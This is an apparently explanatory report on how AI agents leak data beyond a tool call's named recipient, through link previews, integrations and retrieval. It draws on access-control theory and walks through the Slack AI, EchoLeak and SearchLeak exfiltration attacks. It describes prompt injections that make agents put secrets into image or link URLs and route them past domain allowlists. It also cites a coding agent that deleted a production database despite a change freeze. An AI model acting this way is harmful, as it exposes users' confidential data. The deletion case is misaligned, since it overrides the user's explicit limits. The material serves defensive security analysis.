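# Judging the risk of an AI agent's action by its downstream effects rather than its apparent recipient

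## The named recipient and the people who end up with the data

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task set by a person. It may search a mailbox, edit a file, run a command or send a message, choosing each step based on the last. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent as at least one generative AI model and surrounding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools into those that fetch information and those that change something outside the agent.

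The model cannot access a mailbox by itself. It produces a tool call, a proposal for one action that consists of a tool's name and its arguments. For an email, the arguments would be an address, a subject and a text. Other software then carries out the proposal. Before that happens, a program called a permission system can check the call and allow it, block it or refer it to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, built one as a proxy, a program that intercepts every call between the agent and its tools and applies the user's rules before passing anything on.

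Most tool calls that send data name an apparent recipient, which can be a person, service, file or channel. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), a framework for auditing how agents handle private data, the mail tool keeps the address and the message body in separate fields, and the checker receives each as its own input. This makes it simple to test whether the recipient may have the content. But data rarely stays where a tool call puts it. People forward mail, chat programs display links, and companies index their own archives. The eventual audience of an action is everyone who can end up with the data because of it, and that group can be much larger than the one in the address field.

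### One post, three ways out

Suppose a purchasing manager asks her agent to summarise a draft supply contract for her team. The agent writes four paragraphs and adds a link to an outside price-comparison site, with the supplier's name and the agreed price in the URL. It then proposes a tool call that would post all this to the team's private channel. The call passes the test above because all six members of the channel are allowed to see the contract.

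When the chat program displays the post, it automatically fetches the linked page so that it can show a title or an image under the link. This is called a link preview. Fetching the page sends the full address to the site's server, so the site's operator now has the supplier's name and the price, even though nobody clicked on anything. In this route, called rendering, data leaves because software displays a message. This setup is ordinary. According to Slack's developer guide, *Unfurling links in messages*, Slack's servers fetch every link in a message to find out what kind of content it points to, and previews are on by default for posts by both apps and people. Developers can turn previews off for a single message, and Slack advises them to consider doing so when a language model wrote the text.

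The second route is forwarding, in which a service passes on what it receives. Last spring the team installed an integration that copies each new post into a channel shared with a partner logistics company. The partner's staff can therefore read the whole summary, whereas the price-comparison site received only what was in the address.

The third takes longer. The channel saves its history to a document site that somebody once opened to everyone in the company. Two months later, an engineer in another department asks the company's search assistant what the firm pays for steel, and the assistant answers from the summary. This is retrieval, in which stored data surfaces only when a query brings it up. Minasyan (2025), in *Mitigate Oversharing to Govern Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agents*, explains that Microsoft's assistant draws on whatever the person asking has permission to open. He traces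 most oversharing inside companies to configuration rather than malice. Typical faults are sites open to the whole organisation, sharing defaults set to "everyone", and folders whose permissions no longer match their site's.

The tool call is identical in all three cases and in a fourth, where the channel has no previews, no integration and a closed archive, so the data reaches only six people. Whether the post is harmful depends on facts about the channel and its surroundings, none of which appear in the call's arguments. The cases also differ in how long someone has to intervene. A preview goes out within seconds, too fast for anyone to take the post back, but someone who noticed the open archive in the first two months could still have closed it.

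### Exposure, sinks and destruction

All three outcomes are downstream effects, meaning that other software or people cause them after the tool call has finished. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of safety tests for agents, separates such effects from misdelivery. One of its categories covers output that goes to the wrong destination, and another covers output that looks normal where the agent produces it but becomes unsafe once another system or viewer interprets it.

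A downstream effect counts as exposure when data reaches someone in the eventual audience who had no permission to have it. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) defines permission exactly by giving each sensitive fact *f* an allow-set *A(f)*, the people authorised to know it. Let *R* be the people who make up the apparent recipient and *E* the eventual audience. A check on the apparent recipient tests whether *R* ⊆ *A(f)*, meaning that everyone in *R* is in the allow-set. Avoiding exposure requires *E* ⊆ *A(f)*. Since *E* normally contains *R*, a call that fails the first condition also fails the second, but a call can pass the first and fail the second. In the example, *R* is the six team members, and *E* also includes the site's operator, the partner's staff and every colleague who can open the archive.

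Deciding who belongs in *A(f)* is harder than defining it. The archive's settings gave the engineer access, but the purchasing team never meant her to have it. Exposure here depends on what the team intended, so she is outside the allow-set. Staab and colleagues take their standard from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that a flow of information is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. Those norms cover who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. In their benchmark the allow-sets are a hidden answer key, but a working permission system must infer them or ask for them. It can also be hard to decide whether someone holds a fact, because they may be able to infer it from other information. One agent in their tests gave out only the specifications of a telecoms closet, which in context could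 reveal a commercial server setup tied to a breach of the lease.

A sink is a place where data can leave the control of the system that tracks it. *AgentPrivArena* classifies every tool as locating records, returning their contents or transmitting data to a destination, and only tools in the last class can leak data. This division suits a web browser less well than a mail service, because opening a page also sends a request to a server, and Kim and colleagues count automatic link fetching among the ways private data gets out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines a sink more broadly, as any capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, including following a link. The private team channel is a sink under either definition, and the agent's own software cannot track the post once it is there.

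Permission systems also guard against destruction, which is easily confused with exposure. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the permission system in the company's coding agent, puts "destroy or exfiltrate" in a single group of block rules, though the harms are different. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists a case in which a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's production database despite an explicit freeze on changes. The founder lost data, but nobody learned anything they should not have known. A backup can reverse a deletion, but it cannot make a partner forget a price they have read. Deletion is also usually easier to notice because something is missing, whereas exposure leaves the original in place. And the target of a deletion is usually the resource named in the call, although an agent can delete a resource that looks private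 and turns out to be shared.

### Attack, mistake and overreach

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action, and the contract summary can illustrate three of them. The first is an attack. The supplier, or someone with access to its files, hides an instruction in the contract for any AI system that reads it to add the price-comparison link. This is prompt injection if the agent follows the instruction as though it came from the user. In crude versions, the attacker tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions. OpenAI has found that the most effective real attacks now look more like social engineering, in which a con artist makes a plausible request to an employee.

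This can also happen without an attacker. The agent may add the link because price comparisons are useful, and post to the channel because nothing in its context mentions the integration, so it misjudges how far the action reaches. Or the manager may have asked for a summary for herself alone, and the agent shared it with the team without being asked. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* uses the term "boundary violation" for an agent doing more than the user requested. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) notes that even cooperative agents can carry a sensitive value from one tool to another or run a consequential call that "looked locally reasonable". Anthropic's fourth reason is a model that pursues a goal of its own.

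The permission system may receive an identical call whichever of these prompted it, so Anthropic concludes that the defence is to block the action regardless of the cause. This is sound for classifying calls, because motive doesn't affect who reads the price, though it does matter for fixing the agent afterwards.

Exposure without an attacker is common in tests. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a study for the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) tested three agents on 12 routine office and customer-service tasks. No agent completed all 12 both correctly and safely. One of the study's five types of failure, "audience awareness", covers sending information to the wrong audience or channel even though it would not be sensitive elsewhere. In a pilot with the agent OpenClaw, Staab and colleagues found 87 privacy failures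 in 240 steps, and in 67 of the 87 the agent had completed the user's task. One agent, asked to schedule a termination meeting, disclosed a covert investigation to the employee the company was about to dismiss.

These scenarios are synthetic, and their designers planted secrets in them, so 87 in 240 is not an estimate for ordinary office work. The figures are also weak evidence about leaks like the one in the contract summary. In the larger benchmark that followed the pilot, more than nine in ten leaking steps involved email, and most failures were direct disclosures or oversharing, which a good check on recipient and content could catch. The benchmark's judges examine the agent's own outbound actions and don't count what a chat program or an integration does with a post afterwards.

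### Two ways to be wrong

Permission systems have three main ways to tell the harmless post from the harmful one without asking a person. Fixed rules compare the tool, command or destination with lists, such as an allowlist of destinations that need no further check. Taint tracking labels the contract with who may read it, copies the label to the summary, and checks it when the summary reaches a sink. A model judge is a separate AI model that reads the proposed call and some of its context, then decides whether to allow it.

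Whichever method it uses, a permission system can err in two directions. Its miss rate is the share of harmful actions that it lets through, and its false-block rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks. (Statisticians know these as the false-negative and false-positive rates.)

In an invented set of 1,000 tool calls, 50 are harmful and 950 are harmless. The set includes 105 posts like the contract summary, of which 10 lead to exposure and 95 do not, and the calls themselves contain nothing that distinguishes the two groups. Among the other calls, the system misses 2 harmful ones and wrongly blocks 19 harmless ones. The rest of its errors depend on how it treats the posts.

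| Treatment of the 105 posts | Harmful calls let through | Miss rate | Harmless calls blocked | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow all | 12 of 50 | 24% | 19 of 950 | 2% |
| Block all | 2 of 50 | 4% | 114 of 950 | 12% |
| Look up each channel's previews, integrations and archive, then block the suspect ones | 4 of 50 | 8% | 38 of 950 | 4% |

A system that sees only the call can get the results in the first row, the second, or something between them; blocking a random half of the posts would give results about midway. Lowering one error rate usually raises the other because some harmful and harmless calls look the same to the system, and changing the threshold allows or blocks them all together. The third row is better than any such compromise because the system also uses facts from outside the call. In this invented case, the lookup catches 8 of the 10 harmful posts and wrongly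 blocks 19 of the 95 harmless ones.

Yan points out that treating a dangerous tool as harmless may let it bypass the rule meant for it, while treating a harmless tool as dangerous usually means a needless prompt or block. The first error is more serious, which is a reason to be strict, up to a point. In the second row, 114 of the 162 calls the system blocks are harmless, so more than two-thirds of its blocks are false alarms.

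Both rates also depend on first judging which calls were harmful, and the apparent recipient can mislead an evaluator as easily as it misleads a permission system. An evaluator who labelled the 1,000 calls by recipient alone would count all 105 posts as harmless, because they went to the user's own team. That leaves 40 harmful calls, of which the system in the first row misses 2. The evaluator would report a miss rate of 5%, when the real rate is 24%.

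## What access-control theory says about where data can go

The gap between the named recipient and the eventual audience is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s many people shared one large computer and ran each other's programs, and anyone who gave data to another person's program had little way of knowing where it went next. Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may use which file or program. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, observed that most access-control mechanisms of the time controlled immediate access to an object but did not account for the paths its contents could follow afterwards.

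### Handing data to someone else's program

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a service, a program owned by someone else, and gives it confidential input. The service needs the input to do its work, so the customer is right to grant access. The confinement problem is how to stop the service from passing that input to anyone other than the customer, especially the service's owner.

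Lampson listed the ways he could think of for a service to leak data. It can store the data in its own memory until its owner next calls it. It can write a file in the owner's directory or send the owner a message. It can hide a few bits in the bill, which the owner has to see to get paid. It can also vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time can read the signal from the slowdowns. Lampson called this last method a covert channel, one that nobody intended to carry information.

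A program that never calls any other program cannot leak, but Lampson dismissed total isolation as impractical, since even a request to the operating system is a call. He proposed a weaker rule, transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. He added a rule called masking, under which the customer determines what goes into the bill and the covert channels, for instance by working out the bill from published prices.

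Checking the first recipient is not enough because of transitivity. A permission system that approves a post to a chat service controls only that step. The chat service then runs its own previews and integrations, so either the user trusts all of that software or something has to confine it too. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in even a moderately complex system.

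A non-malicious program can also do damage if someone else chooses its target. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run, had special permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

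In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the output was correct until Tymshare gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from both the user and the company, but no way to indicate which it was using for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two sources of authority. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorise whoever holds them to use it. Under that system, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and he had none for the billing records.

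An agent that reads untrusted documents is in the same position as the Tymshare compiler, although the Tymshare user destroyed data and exposed none. The agent acts with its user's authority over mail and files, and a stranger's text may influence which address it writes to. Capabilities would help because a name in a stranger's document would carry no authority by itself, but they would not determine who reads the data later. A user can give the program a valid capability for a shared folder, and everyone with access to the folder can then read what the program puts there.

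### A rule for every step

Denning's model attaches a security class to every file, variable or user. The class works as a label for the information held there. An arrow between two classes, A → B, means that information in class A may flow into class B. A second symbol, ⊕, gives the class of anything computed from several inputs. If a program computes a value from objects *a₁* to *aₙ* and stores it in *b*, the flow rule requires

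class(*a₁*) ⊕ … ⊕ class(*aₙ*) → class(*b*).

One of Denning's examples is a system that holds medical, financial and criminal records. Each class is a set of tags, ⊕ merges the sets, and data may flow only to a place that has at least the same tags. Suppose a program summarises a clinic note and a bank statement together, and suppose these people have clearance:

| Data | Label | Who may read it |
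|---|---|---|
| Clinic note | {medical} | Ana, Ben, Carol |
| Bank statement | {financial} | Ben, Carol, Dev |
| Summary of both | {medical, financial} | Ben, Carol |

The summary may go into a file labelled {medical, financial} or one with all three tags. It may not go into a file labelled {medical}, although the clinic note alone could. Adding a source can shrink the set of permitted readers but never enlarge it. This matters for an agent whose usual job is to combine information.

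Denning also required the arrow to be transitive, so that A → B and B → C imply A → C. A sequence of operations is therefore secure if each operation is secure, so checking one step at a time limits who can eventually receive the data, provided every later step applies the same rule to the same labels. Transitivity can also reveal a contradiction in a company's settings. If a contract may go to the team channel, and the channel's contents may go to a partner, the policy already allows the contract to go to the partner. A company that objects has to forbid one of the two steps.

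Some early systems enforced the rule by assigning each running program a class. The program could read only from classes whose data was allowed to flow into its class, and write only to classes that data from its class was allowed to flow into. This was safe but coarse. A program cleared to read medical files couldn't write to an unlabelled file, even when the text had nothing medical in it. Label systems built for agents apply the same rule to tool calls.

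Data can also flow without any copying. Denning's example is the statement "if *a* = 0 then set *b* to 0", where *b* starts at some other value. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never ran. An agent told to email a supplier only if a credit check fails would likewise reveal a good result by not sending the email. Denning's model covers such implicit flows but leaves out covert channels like the load on the machine.

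### Predicting who can get access

Denning made security easy to decide by restricting what a system may do. A designer might prefer to avoid those restrictions and instead calculate who could eventually gain access to a file. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman studied whether this calculation is possible.

They represented permissions as a table called an access matrix, with a row for each subject (an active party such as a user or a running program) and a column for each object (such as a file). Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object. To change the table, a command first checks whether certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give a friend the right to read it.

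The safety question is whether some sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can put a particular right into a cell that did not contain it. An owner can always give a right away, so the answer would usually be a trivial yes. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted subjects from the table before asking the question.

They proved that no algorithm can answer the question for every system, by showing that a set of commands can imitate a Turing machine, an abstract computer with a tape of cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of internal states. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol in the cell becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. Ownership rights link each subject to the next to keep the cells in order. One more right records both the head's position and the machine's state. Each move becomes a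 command that checks for the current state and symbol and replaces them, and if the head runs off the end of the tape, the command creates a new subject. The right for the machine's final state appears in the table only if the machine reaches that state. Computer scientists already knew that no algorithm can predict this for every Turing machine, so none can decide safety for every protection system.

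Safety is undecidable for protection systems in general, and there is at least one particular system for which no algorithm gives the right answer from every starting table. Safety is decidable when each command performs only one operation, though Harrison and colleagues thought such systems too limited to be realistic. It is also decidable when no command can create anything and, for a similar reason, on a real computer, which can hold only a limited number of objects. But the general problem without creation is complete for polynomial space, so the time needed probably grows exponentially with the size of the table.

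Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found two errors in the original paper, neither in the main theorem. One was in a proof about single-operation commands, which they repaired. The other concerned the link between the general question and the question about one particular object. They also showed that safety remains undecidable when the question names the subject, the object and the right, as when a company asks whether a given outsider could ever read a given file.

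The take-grant model was a response to this negative result. As Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, explains, it fixes the rules in advance instead of allowing any commands a designer can write. Permissions form a graph in which an arrow from one party to another carries a list of rights. There are four rules:

- **Take:** a subject with the take right over another party can copy any right that party holds.
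- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over another party can give it any right the subject holds.
- **Create:** a subject can make a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up rights.

Under these rules, an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the size of the graph whether someone can obtain a right, even though subjects can keep creating new things. If every party is a subject, a person can obtain a right over a file exactly when a chain of take and grant arrows connects them to someone who already has it.

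The arrows in the chain can point either way. In Snyder's example, *a* can grant rights to *c* but can't take any from it, and *c* holds a right over *b*. *a* creates an object *d* and gives *c* the right to grant things to *d*. *c* then grants *d* its right over *b*, and *a* takes that right from *d*. So a permission that appears to let rights move only from *a* to *c* can also let them move from *c* to *a*, if *c* cooperates. Snyder also worked out how many parties have to cooperate for a given transfer, and when someone can obtain a right even though its original holders refuse to grant it.

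### Knowing the data without holding a right

A person can learn what is in a file without having the right to open it. Bishop and Snyder (1979) added this possibility to the take-grant model in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. They called acquisition *de jure* when a user reads information by direct authority, and *de facto* when the user gets it, usually with someone's help, without necessarily having that authority.

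Their example has three users. Charlie can read File 3, and he shares a mailbox file with Baker. Abel has no right to File 3, but he has the take right over Baker. Charlie copies File 3 into the mailbox, perhaps believing that only Baker will see it. The model shows how Abel gets the contents:

1. Abel takes from Baker the right to read the mailbox.
2. Charlie writes to the mailbox and Abel reads it, so information can pass from Charlie to Abel.
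3. Charlie can read File 3, so its contents can pass through him to Abel.

Abel never holds a right to File 3, and a check on who may open that file would find nothing wrong. A check on Charlie's intended recipient would also pass. The data eventually reaches more people than Charlie intended because of a permission between Abel and Baker that does not involve Charlie.

Bishop and Snyder proved that an algorithm can test in linear time whether one party can come to know what another holds, including cases that mix both kinds of acquisition. The answer depends on which parties the model treats as active. Two passive objects in a row stop *de facto* transfer, because a file can't copy itself into another file. If the modeller represents a chat channel as a plain file, data may therefore appear to stop there. If the modeller adds the integration that reads the channel and writes to another one,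 the path continues. Bishop and Snyder leave the choice of what to include to whoever builds the model.

### What follows for a system with fixed tools

Harrison and colleagues noted that their undecidability theorem leaves room for deciding safety in individual or restricted cases, so a particular agent is still worth analyzing. If an agent has a dozen tools, and someone knows every channel, integration and reader those tools can reach, the paths form a finite graph that an ordinary search can cover quickly.

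That graph is hard to obtain. A company may know its own channels and sharing settings but not which services a partner has connected at its own end, so finding no path means only that there is none in the part someone has mapped. The tools may also be less fixed than they look, because an agent that can run any command or create sharing links can add new paths after the check.

The question is also difficult to use because these models work out what *could* happen, and Bishop and Snyder assume that everyone cooperates. In an office, almost anyone could receive almost anything, since any colleague can paste a message into an email. A permission system that blocked every call with such a path would have a very high false-block rate. Removing trusted subjects from the model, as Harrison and colleagues advise, makes the question more useful. If the analyst removes the people as trusted and leaves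 in the software that forwards, fetches or indexes automatically, the search finds who can get the data without any further human decision, though it still misses cases where a trusted colleague carelessly passes the data on.

### Restrictions that travel with the data

Another approach is to make the restriction follow the data instead of predicting where the data will go. U.S. intelligence agencies did this for paper documents with a marking called ORCON, for originator control. Anyone who receives a document with this marking needs the originator's approval before passing it on. Park and Sandhu (2002), in *Originator Control in Usage Control*, contrast this with ordinary file permissions, under which a person who copies a file often owns the copy and can share it freely. Under originator control, the restriction also covers new documents that include the original.

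Early computer versions relied on a central authority that checked every access, so they worked only inside a closed system. Park and Sandhu wanted to extend the policy beyond closed systems with usage control, which governs what recipients do with data after receiving it. The sender encrypts the data in a digital container. Only trusted software on the recipient's machine can open the container, and that software follows a licence stating whether the recipient may read, print or save the contents. The originator can also let a recipient issue licences to further readers. *Usage Control*, a set of lecture slides by Sandhu and Park (2003), criticises traditional access control for making its decision before access and exercising no control afterwards.

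The weak point is the recipient's machine. Park and Sandhu concede that it is still not easy to build software that remains trustworthy on a hostile computer. A person can also retype what is on the screen. An agent that summarises a protected document has to read the decrypted text, and its summary carries no restriction unless the software around the agent adds one. Most chat services do not run the originator's software, so in practice the protection ends once the text is posted to one of them.

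Originator control lets one party decide where data can go, and that party may be wrong or may have no right to decide. Under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, whether a flow is appropriate depends instead on the norms of the setting, so changing the type of information or the terms on which it is shared can make an appropriate flow inappropriate.

Suppose an employee tells the personnel office about a diagnosis, in confidence, so that it can arrange sick leave. If the office tells her manager the diagnosis, it violates the terms on which she shared the information. Few people would object if the office instead told him that she will be away until March. The sender, recipient and subject are the same, but the type of information is different. With her consent, the office could pass on the diagnosis as well. A list of approved recipients would treat all three messages alike, because it specifies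 only who may receive messages.

Each further transfer is a new flow with its own norms, so a second transfer can be inappropriate even if the first was appropriate. This makes the theory well suited to judging downstream effects, but it gives no way to find out whether a second transfer will happen. A tool call also seldom includes the terms on which the user first received the information, and people disagree about norms.

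### Scoring the risk

Before language models, some researchers tried to replace yes-or-no access decisions with numbers. In *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007) argued that rigid rules in organisations that handle classified information either block sharing that people need or lead to ad hoc exceptions whose total risk nobody calculates. Their system, Fuzzy MLS, defines risk as the probability of damage multiplied by the value of the damage.

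The system compares the result with a soft boundary and a higher, hard boundary. It allows an access below the soft boundary and denies one above the hard boundary. Between the two, it allows the access but adds precautions, such as closer auditing, and can count the extra risk against the user. In one version, each user has a line of risk credit, as on a credit card, and managers later compare what the user achieved with the risk the user took.

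One objection is that nobody has measured the probabilities. Cheng and colleagues rank accesses by how likely misuse seems, then assign each rank a probability. They require only that the probability rises with the rank, and they admit that the assignment is a guess. That guess can decide whether the system allows an access. In an invented example, a leak would do 1,000 units of damage, the soft boundary is 5 and the hard boundary is 50. The same ranking could fit a probability of 0.1%, 1% or 10%. At 0.1% the risk is 1 and the system allows the access. At 1% the risk is 10 and the system adds precautions. At 10% the risk is 100 and the system refuses.

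Cheng and colleagues reply that every access-control policy is a guess about the future, and that theirs at least makes the guess explicit. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks an allowlist avoids guessing. Cheng and colleagues also expect organisations to adjust the probabilities with experience, but that requires knowing when leaks occurred, and Lampson had pointed out that a leak generally leaves no sign. An organisation that rarely detects leaks could keep lowering its estimates while the real risk stays the same.

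The estimate of damage can also be unreliable. *Risk Based Access Control with Uncertain and Time-Dependent Sensitivity* (Clark, Tapiador and colleagues, 2010) extended the approach to labels that are uncertain or change over time. *Risk-based access control systems built on fuzzy inferences* warns that a malicious user may do damage before precautions take effect.

Some of the uncertainty is also avoidable, because someone can look up a channel's settings. Estimating a probability makes more sense for things the settings don't show, such as whether a colleague with legitimate access will forward the summary.

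## When displaying a message sends data out

Before an agent posts, someone can look up whether the chat program is set to fetch links and images. In the contract example, a link preview gave away the supplier's name and price because the agent had written them into the link's address. An image also has an address, so it can leak data in the same way. After the server's name, an address usually has a path and parameters, which identify the page or image to return and can also hold other data.

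Suppose an agent answers a question about an invoice in the user's own chat window, and the answer includes an image whose URL ends with the invoice total.

1. The chat program receives the answer as text and finds the image's address in it.
2. To draw the image, the program sends a request to the server named in the address. The request includes the rest of the address, and so the total.
3. The server records the request in its log, as web servers normally do.
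4. The server returns a picture or an error.

By step 3, whoever runs the server has received the total, even if no picture appears. The user sees an image or a broken-image icon in a conversation with no other members.

Microsoft (2025), describing its defences against prompt injection, lists images and clickable links as separate ways for data to get out, because an image needs no action from the user. Link previews also need no action, but a different computer may send the request.

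| What the message contains | Which computer sends the request | When the data leaves |
|---|---|---|
| An image | The reader's device | When the message appears on the screen |
| A link with a preview | In Slack, the company's own servers | Soon after the agent posts, even if nobody reads the message |
| A link without a preview | The reader's device | When somebody clicks, if anybody does |

The computer that sends the request determines which defences apply. A web page can restrict what the reader's browser loads, but this does not affect requests from a messaging company's servers.

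### Slack AI and the link that needed a click

Slack AI answers questions by searching a company's Slack messages. In August 2024, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* how someone with an account in the same workspace could use it to get data out of a private channel. In the demonstration, a user keeps an API key, a secret string that gives software access to a service, in a channel with no other members. The attacker creates a public channel that nobody else joins and posts instructions for the model there.

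Slack AI searches all public channels, including ones the user hasn't joined. When the user asks for the key, the model therefore receives both the key and the attacker's instructions. It replies with what looks like an error message and a link for logging in again. The apparent recipient of this reply is the user, who already had the key, but the link's address contains the key, so clicking it sends the key to the attacker's server.

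The leak required a click, so the user had a chance to stop it. Hovering over the link showed the outside address with the key in it. Little else looked wrong, because the answer cited only the user's private channel, although the attacker's message had shaped it.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 14 August. Five days later Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient, because letting any member of a workspace search its public channels was "intended behavior". Slack was right about who may read the attacker's message, but PromptArmor's complaint was about where the key could go next. Willison (2024), a software developer who often writes about prompt injection, concluded that Slack did not yet understand the problem. PromptArmor went public on 20 August and Slack deployed a patch the same day. Slack (2024) described the flaw as a way to phish users "under very limited and specific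 circumstances" and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their mail, files and Teams chats. Attackers could exploit it without the user clicking anything. The research group Aim Labs discovered it, and Ravia (2025) explains how it worked in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

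The attacker sends an employee an email, which passes a filter meant to detect prompt injection. The email has no effect until the employee asks Copilot a question and Copilot's search retrieves it along with internal material. Following the email's instructions, the model picks out the most sensitive information in its context and writes it into a web address in its answer. The address gets past a second filter, meant to remove outside links from answers. In an early version of the attack, the employee had to click a link. Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, which the browser fetches automatically.

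The apparent recipient was the employee, in a private conversation with the assistant. The answer wasn't a tool call, so a permission system that checks only tool calls would never have examined it. Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including the chat history and any documents the search had retrieved.

Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent. He compares it to an unprivileged program that reaches protected resources through a privileged one, which was also the weakness in Hardy's compiler. An outsider who emails a company has no permission to read its files, but the assistant that reads the email does.

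Copilot's page had another defence, a content security policy. This is a set of rules that includes a list of the domains from which the browser may load images. The list had a few dozen domains, most of them Microsoft's own, and the browser blocked images from anywhere else.

Aim Labs searched the approved domains for a service that would forward a request. One in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service that fetches outside content had no such condition, and it accepts the outside address as part of its own URL. The browser sent a request to Teams, which the policy allowed, and Teams then fetched the attacker's address with the data in it. Browsers apply a content security policy only to their own requests, so nothing checked the request that Teams made.

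A list of approved domains is therefore another check on the apparent recipient. It confirms that the first server to receive a web request is approved, but doesn't limit where that server sends the data. Under Lampson's transitivity rule, Copilot's page could have used the Teams service only if the service was itself confined, for instance by refusing to fetch outside addresses.

According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft completed the fix in May, and both made the flaw public on 11 June. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said that no customers had been affected. Before the fix, as far as Aim Labs knew, administrators had no setting that could have prevented the attack.

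Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft changed Copilot to strip certain links and embedded images from incoming outside content, and to let customers restrict its use of outside messages. These changes limit what the model reads but don't stop an approved Microsoft service from fetching an outside address.

Reddy and Gujral also mapped which defences should stop each step of the attack, working from public reports without reproducing it. They expect a strict content security policy to block both the automatic image and the Teams detour, but it would do so only if none of the domains it allows will fetch an address on someone else's behalf. Copilot's page already had a policy when EchoLeak succeeded, and the weakness was one of the many domains it allowed.

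### SearchLeak

A year later another entry on the list caused the same problem. SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) is a vulnerability in the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, separate from EchoLeak. The security company Varonis found it, and its report *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack that begins when an employee clicks a link to a genuine Microsoft page. The link contains a search query that Copilot treats as instructions, so the attacker doesn't need to plant an email.

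In the demonstration, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox and begins an answer containing an image whose address includes an email's subject line. Exposing the subject line alone can do harm, because services often put one-time security codes in it.

Microsoft's Copilot had a safeguard that turned dangerous markup in its answers into plain text, so that a browser would show the code for an image instead of loading the image. But the safeguard ran only when an answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer while still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by then. The request went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which was an approved domain. Bing lets people search with a picture by supplying its web address, so Bing's servers fetched the attacker's address.

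Bing was already on the list of approved domains that Ravia published in 2025. That July, between the EchoLeak and SearchLeak incidents, Microsoft wrote that it responds to a reported flaw by looking for variants and protecting against the general class. On this evidence, its search for EchoLeak variants either did not cover every approved domain or missed what Bing could do. Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and has fixed it. Varonis advises companies to treat any approved domain that fetches user-supplied addresses as a possible route for data to leave.

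Security researchers call SearchLeak a "one-click" attack. The Slack AI attack also needed one click, but at a later stage. That click sent the key, so a careful user could read the answer first and prevent the leak by not clicking. In SearchLeak, the click started the search, before any address contained a secret, and everything afterwards ran without the employee.

### Previews in messaging apps

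Many people now talk to agents through messaging apps, which had link previews long before agents used them. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* explains that if the app previews an agent's links, data can leave as soon as the agent replies. An attack like the one on Slack AI would then no longer need a click.

PromptArmor tested this by running a website that recorded every preview request it received and inviting people to have their own agents post a link to the site. Participants could then report which combinations of agent and app had produced a request and which had not.

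OpenClaw on Telegram was exposed with its default settings. Users could end the exposure by turning off link previews with one line in OpenClaw's settings file. *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews*, Apostol's news report of 11 February 2026, also lists Microsoft Teams with agents from Copilot Studio, Microsoft's agent-building product, and names Slack and Discord among the affected platforms.

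A logged request is good evidence that a pairing fetches links, at least in that participant's configuration. A report of no request is weaker evidence, because the participant may have turned previews off and forgotten. People also chose whether to take part, so the number of reports about a pairing partly reflects how popular it was. The test covered only the fetching, not whether an attacker could get the agent to write a harmful link, which depends on the agent and on what it reads.

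Even so, the Telegram result is a problem for any permission system that classifies actions by agent, tool and recipient, because the same agent can send the same message to the same person and whether the data leaks depends on a setting. PromptArmor wants messaging companies to offer that setting for individual chats and channels, so that a team could have a channel where agents post and nothing fetches their links. At present, each agent's developer has to know that the setting exists and use it.

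### Messages to the user's own inbox

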